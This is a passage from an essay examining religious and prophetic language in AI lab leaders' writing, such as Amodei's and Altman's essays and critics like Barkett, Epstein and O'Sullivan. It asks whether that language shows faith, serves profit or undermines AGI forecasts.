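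Amodei said he had rarely talked about AI's benefits partly because he disliked hearing AI leaders talk about the future as if they had to bring it about single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". He thought it was dangerous to see practical technological goals in religious terms.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei extended this objection to pessimists and warned against thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way. Yet he also described humanity as entering a "rite of passage", a term that the ethnographer Arnold van Gennep introduced for ceremonies such as initiations and funerals. The term is now an ordinary idiom, and his use of it shows how hard it is to write about a great change without borrowing from religion. Altman became more definite about timing, saying at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that early forms of superintelligence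 might be only a couple of years away. His September 2024 estimate of "a few thousand days" had pointed to the early 2030s.

### Barkett's reading of the essays

Barkett, of Columbia University, used critical discourse analysis, a kind of close reading that looks at what a text includes, what it omits and how its wording serves the writer's position. He read each essay separately, then looked for what they shared despite their differences in style, and found four rhetorical moves in both.

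| Move | Altman's essay | Amodei's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Self-exemption: disowning the role of prophet while playing it | Grants that this "will not be an entirely positive story", then turns to the "tremendous" upside | Criticises leaders who talk like prophets, then forecasts doubled lifespans |
| Teleological naturalization: making AGI look like the next step in history | Goes from the Stone Age through the Industrial Age to the "Intelligence Age" | Says AI will speed humanity toward democracy, where it "was already headed" |
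| Qualified acknowledgment: admitting a problem, then absorbing it into the optimism | Expects jobs to change but has "no fear that we'll run out of things to do" | Lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, then expects discoveries in biology to come at least ten times faster |
| Implicit indispensability: making the company central without saying so | Uses a "we" that could mean humanity or OpenAI | Describes a future that needs powerful AI, but names Anthropic only twice |

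Barkett concludes that the resemblance comes at least partly from the two companies' shared position. Both build a technology that they say will change civilisation, under heavy scrutiny and with few settled rules. He thinks this pushes their leaders toward writing the same kind of essay whatever their personalities, which is why he calls the vision "compulsory".

The point about history is the most convincing, especially for Altman. A list of ages makes AGI look inevitable and leaves out the investors and executives who chose to pay for it. Self-exemption is much less clearly a shared move, since only Amodei's essay contains a real disavowal. Altman conceded that AI carries risks, but that isn't the same as denying that he is a prophet, and it could equally be called qualified acknowledgment.

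The evidence is also thin for a claim about what a company's position compels its leaders to write. Barkett examined only two essays, chosen partly because they were so similar in kind, and no second reader checked whether they would notice the same moves. He acknowledges that imitation or shared market pressures may explain some of the resemblance, and that he had no comparable company to test the idea against. Executives selling railways or gene therapy may write about the future in much the same way. He also says his method cannot show how audiences responded to the essays.

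Barkett's account of self-exemption also raises the question of whether Amodei could have disowned prophecy in any way Barkett would accept. Barkett's test is that a genuine hedge would narrow the claims that follow it, introduce real alternatives, or still matter by the end of the essay, so Amodei could in principle have passed by predicting less.

But Barkett gives Amodei little credit for restraint. Amodei gave five reasons why intelligence alone can't speed everything up, including the slowness of physical experiments and the need for data. He settled on a century of progress at most, though he was open to a thousand years' worth. Barkett treats the numbers as a device to make the vision look calculated. He also reads Amodei's near-silence about Anthropic as a sign of how central the company is, though frequent mentions would presumably have counted as advertising. If restraint and boasting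 both support Barkett's reading, we can't use it to tell a sincere disavowal from an insincere one.

Barkett could fairly reply that he wasn't writing about sincerity. He writes that the contradiction is not evidence of bad faith, and his argument concerns the authority an essay gives its writer, which could be the same whether or not the writer is honest. But this means the study can't show that Amodei secretly sees himself as a prophet.

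Amodei's objection was also narrower than Barkett suggests. He objected to leaders who cast themselves as saviours, and a large forecast alone isn't messianic in that sense. An epidemiologist who predicts the end of malaria isn't claiming that she will end it. Amodei's position is more awkward than the epidemiologist's because the company he runs is building what he predicts. Nothing he could write in a preface would settle whether he means what he says about prophets. His stance on rules that let someone else decide how fast Anthropic may develop AI would be better evidence.

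## What the religious language does and does not show about the labs

Commentators have drawn three conclusions from this language: that faith drives the people at the labs, that the language is a way to gain money or power, and that the labs' forecasts are unreliable. None follows from the others. An executive can talk about salvation only to impress investors, without believing in it, and a believer's forecast can still come true.

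### The argument that faith drives the labs

Epstein makes the broadest case, concluding that technology is now a religion. He argues that tech culture repeats the main features of traditional religion, including prophets, hopes of immortality and even a hell, and that people evolved such patterns to deal with anxiety about life, death and the future. The hell is Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a user called Roko posted on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI. In it, a future superintelligence tortures everyone who heard of it and failed to help create it, because it wants to have existed as early as possible. The forum's founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, banned discussion of the idea, saying it had psychologically harmed some readers. Publishers Weekly reports Epstein's view that technology has produced the most significant mass conversion since the Roman emperor Constantine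 put a Christian symbol on his soldiers' shields in 312.

Most of his examples come from outside the labs. For example, Lincoln Cannon, who told him that the resurrection of the dead and the technological singularity are "the same thing", is a Mormon theologian who runs a supplements company. LessWrong is closer to the labs. Will Douglas Heaven wrote in MIT Technology Review that many engineers at top AI companies grew up reading Yudkowsky, and Altman said in 2023 that Yudkowsky "got many of us interested in AGI". But Yudkowsky has put the chance that AGI ends in catastrophe as high as 99.5% and wants the work to stop, so an engineer who read him and then took a job building AGI had not simply accepted his teaching.

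People close to the labs disagree about whether anyone means the religious words. In *Searching for God in Silicon Valley*, Balwit (2026), who is chief of staff to Amodei at Anthropic, calls "building God" a running joke at Bay Area parties and writes that "no one I have met means it literally". In *At the epicenter of AI, Pope Leo's warnings are dismissed*, Metz (2026) quotes Rayan Krishnan, whose company Vals AI tests models, as saying that people talk of building a "machine God" and are "not saying that ironically or in jest".

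Both could be right. Balwit denies only that the machine will be supernatural, and someone can seriously intend to build a machine with enormous powers, and call it God, without thinking that it will be. Jeremy Nixon, who co-founded AGI House, a San Francisco group house where lab researchers meet, told Metz that AI was "analogous to the Second Coming". His reasons were practical. He expects AI to do what religions say their gods can do, such as cure diseases.

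Balwit has an interest in making her colleagues sound sensible, and Krishnan doesn't work at a lab. Metz calls the belief in a new God or a more powerful species "increasingly common" among researchers, but he quotes only Nixon and Krishnan in support, and the leading labs employ thousands of people. Surveying lab staff about what evidence would make them give up their expectations would be more informative than another quotation.

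Some of these people also practise religion in the ordinary sense. Religion Watch's *Outspoken faith finds a niche in Silicon Valley* (2026) summarises reporting that rank-and-file tech workers are embracing Christianity, partly because of questions raised by AI. Balwit, an agnostic, attends churches and synagogues and prays. If building AI met her religious needs, she would have less reason to do so. Epstein could reply that people can hold two faiths at once, as Cannon does.

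Epstein's second premise is also too broad because, like the functional definitions of religion, it would cover revolutionary parties and the search for a cancer cure. Geraci told AP that human beings are "deeply, profoundly, inherently religious", and that AI may attract people who have set aside the usual approaches to transcendence. If human beings are inherently religious, so are the labs' critics, and the labs are not a special case.

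### The argument from power and profit

Faith in AGI can coexist with a profit motive. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, Maréchal (2026) argues that cult-like beliefs lie behind the hype about AGI, and that this hype was a major part of SpaceX's pitch to investors when it went public in June 2026. But she describes AGI and superintelligence as "sentient, omniscient and omnipotent beings", which goes far beyond the definition in OpenAI's charter. The charter describes AGI as doing most paid work better than people do, and such a system would not have to be conscious or all-knowing.

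O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, is less interested in what the speakers believe than in how their language serves them. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he argues that the prophecy of a godlike machine is "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". He says it draws attention away from harms that AI already does, such as the constant monitoring of warehouse workers, and lets AI executives present themselves as humanity's reluctant guardians, a role that requires huge investment and little regulation.

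In 2025 the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, called AGI "the argument to end all other arguments", since the promise of a machine that will solve everything can be used to justify any harm along the way. Its example was Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, who dismissed AI's harm to the climate on the grounds that people aren't set up to coordinate on climate change, so AGI has the best chance of solving it. Anyone who objects to a data centre's emissions then seems to be delaying the solution, and Schmidt doesn't have to explain how AGI would solve the problem.

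AI labs have a clear financial motive to say AGI is near. Geraci told AP that twenty years ago the fantasy, "true or not", wasn't making much money, but now "there's a financial incentive to Sam Altman saying AGI is right around the corner". An unnamed senior executive at an AI company told MIT Technology Review that AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because if it were any further off, nobody would leave the trading firm Jane Street to work on it.

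So the language is useful to the companies. O'Sullivan also calls its political use "very intentional", but he has less evidence for that. His main example is Altman's firing in 2023, when Microsoft sided with Altman, employees threatened to leave and the board gave way. This shows that commercial interests prevailed over the mission, but not that anyone invented the mission to make money, and the board members who fired Altman put the company's commercial future at risk.

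The language also predates the investment in AI labs. O'Sullivan himself traces it to the 1950s, when the mathematician John von Neumann spoke of a coming "singularity". Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested the term AGI for the title of a 2007 book by the researcher Ben Goertzel. Legg told Heaven that talking about AGI in the early 2000s "put you on the lunatic fringe", so the people who did it anyway probably believed in the idea.

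Incentives can still explain why the idea spread. Investors could fund people who already believed it, and those who expected AGI soonest had the most exciting pitch. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, and it fits the history better than O'Sullivan's.

Some people in the industry warn against their own product. The AI Now Institute argues that such warnings make flawed systems look all-powerful and so encourage people to adopt them. This is plausible when an executive says AI could kill everyone and then raises more funding, but less plausible when someone quits. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI, and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". He wrote that executives and senior researchers tone down their language in the press but express fear in private. He also wrote, "This is not a marketing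 stunt," but Solnit (2026) reports in *Yes They Want to Kill Us* that some people suspected one anyway. If even his resignation counts as advertising, nothing anyone at a lab says could count against the theory. Coxon is only one witness, but if he is right, the public language understates what insiders expect.

Talk of gods and doom also turns some people against the labs. In *AI Has a God Problem*, Higgins (2026) describes the clergy's reaction as a new political risk for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina, told his congregation of about 150 that "AI wants to be God". He said that in roughly 50 years of preaching he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy.

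Other clergy had already raised concerns about AI. In 2025 the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Samuel Rodriguez wrote to President Trump to oppose smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control", according to Perrigo's *With Letter to Trump, Evangelical Leaders Join the AI Debate*. Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, in May 2026, to AI. He called for limits on technology companies' power over computing resources, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported, and used the story of the Tower of Babel to warn Silicon Valley against trying to outdo God. The Indian theologian Vinay Samuel said AI had revived an ancient urge "to play God", in Christian Daily International's *AI cannot become conscious, Indian theologian Vinay Samuel argues*.

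The labs' words did not cause all of this. The pope was also worried about jobs and poverty, and some of the Americans Higgins describes are angry about data centres near their homes. But a company that chose its language purely for profit would have good reason to avoid words that a preacher can quote against it. The religious talk is probably sincere in some cases and careless in others.

### From religious language to unreliable forecasts

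In his October 2025 article, Heaven wrote that AGI "is a lot like a conspiracy theory". By his account, a conspiracy theory needs a scheme flexible enough to survive failed predictions, a better future for those who uncover hidden truths, and a hope of salvation. He thought AGI had nearly all of these. When OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed enthusiasts in the summer of 2025, they moved their predictions back rather than conclude that AGI was out of reach. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles, told Heaven about a more extreme case, an Arizona community whose members believed they were immortal. When one of them died, the others decided the person must have done something wrong.

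Heaven also thought the evidence was missing. Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, told him that people treat AGI as imminent and inevitable, "but we really don't have any evidence for it".

He hedged the comparison, writing that AGI is not exactly a conspiracy, that he did not mean to dismiss the field's "often jaw-dropping results", and that the believers might be right. He also raised the charge that belief in AGI is a matter of faith with David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal who expected AGI in about five years. Krueger called it "completely backwards" because he thought the skeptics were the ones denying the obvious.

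A good forecaster would also move a date after a disappointing model, so doing so is not in itself a sign of faith. The community in Arizona never revised its belief. O'Sullivan's better argument about deadlines is that researchers and futurists have been promising human-level AI "in a couple of decades" since at least the mid-20th century. That record is a good reason to distrust any new date, whether or not anyone at OpenAI ever chanted.

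The complaint about missing evidence was much weaker by the end of 2026. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched its reasoning test ARC-AGI-3 in March, people could solve every part of it and the leading models scored under 1%. In November a frontier model scored 100% with a setup adapted for its developer's models, though it scored lower with the standard one. Nixon had told Metz in May that AI was starting to solve mathematical problems that people had struggled with for decades, and by the end of the year it had solved some famous open problems.

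In 2025 the AI Now Institute objected that mathematics tests such as FrontierMath measured only a narrow ability to answer closed questions. Famous open problems are also clearly stated questions, but nobody could have taught the models the answers. The institute also cited a survey in which 76% of nearly 500 AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. The survey came before the 2026 results, and it leaves open whether another approach would work.

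These results don't show that AGI has arrived or that AI will end poverty. A system that is excellent at proofs may still be bad at running a clinical trial. But the results are evidence about what AI can do, so they help in judging the forecasts in a way that the labs' vocabulary does not.

Rejecting a forecast because it sounds like prophecy, or because the forecaster profits from it, is the genetic fallacy, which means judging whether a claim is true by where it came from. A forecaster who profits from a forecast may still be right. Altman's incentive is a good reason to discount his bare assertion that AGI is close, but not to discount a proof that anyone can check.

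*Technofuturism is an Apocalyptic Religion That Wants to Kill Us All* (Kahn, 2026) comes close to this mistake. Kahn first took Musk's prediction that "Money won't matter in 2036" seriously, then decided that it was a religious vision and not an economic prediction. But that prediction can be checked in 2036. Kahn also says that nothing in particular suggests AI will eliminate money by then, which is reason enough to doubt the prediction without calling it religious.

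Epstein thinks technology is a religion, but he doesn't conclude that its promises are false. In Nautilus he calls himself an agnostic about it, because he often can't say whether a given technology will do people good. Moore (2026), in *AI Tech Bros Seem Awful. They Might Be Telling Us the Truth*, makes a similar point in the evangelical magazine Christianity Today, that finding the heads of AI companies off-putting doesn't make them wrong. Moore asks why no one cares that the heads of the most influential companies agree their systems are almost beyond human control.

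### Two phrases without the religious tone

Rewriting a phrase in plain words shows whether it contains a forecast. In his essay, Amodei imagined "the defeat of most diseases" over 5 to 10 years, which sounds apocalyptic. It means that within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI, doctors will be able to prevent or cure most diseases. One could test this by listing the 50 diseases that killed the most people in 2025 and counting each as defeated if its death rate falls by 90%. If only six of the 50 have met that standard after ten years, the forecast was wrong.

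Amodei's prediction is hard to prove wrong for two reasons. He described what could happen if everything goes right, so he could blame a failure on something that went wrong. The ten years also begin only when powerful AI exists, so he could say that it hasn't arrived yet. He could fix the second problem by naming in advance a test that a system must pass for the ten years to begin.

"Feel the AGI" is an instruction that means something like "imagine AGI vividly" or, as Leike used it, "take AGI seriously". It may be good or bad advice, but it can't be true or false. The chant does assume that AGI is coming, but it gives no date or definition, so that assumption can't be proved wrong by any particular date. Sutskever's estimate of 5 to 20 years, by contrast, can be checked by about 2045.
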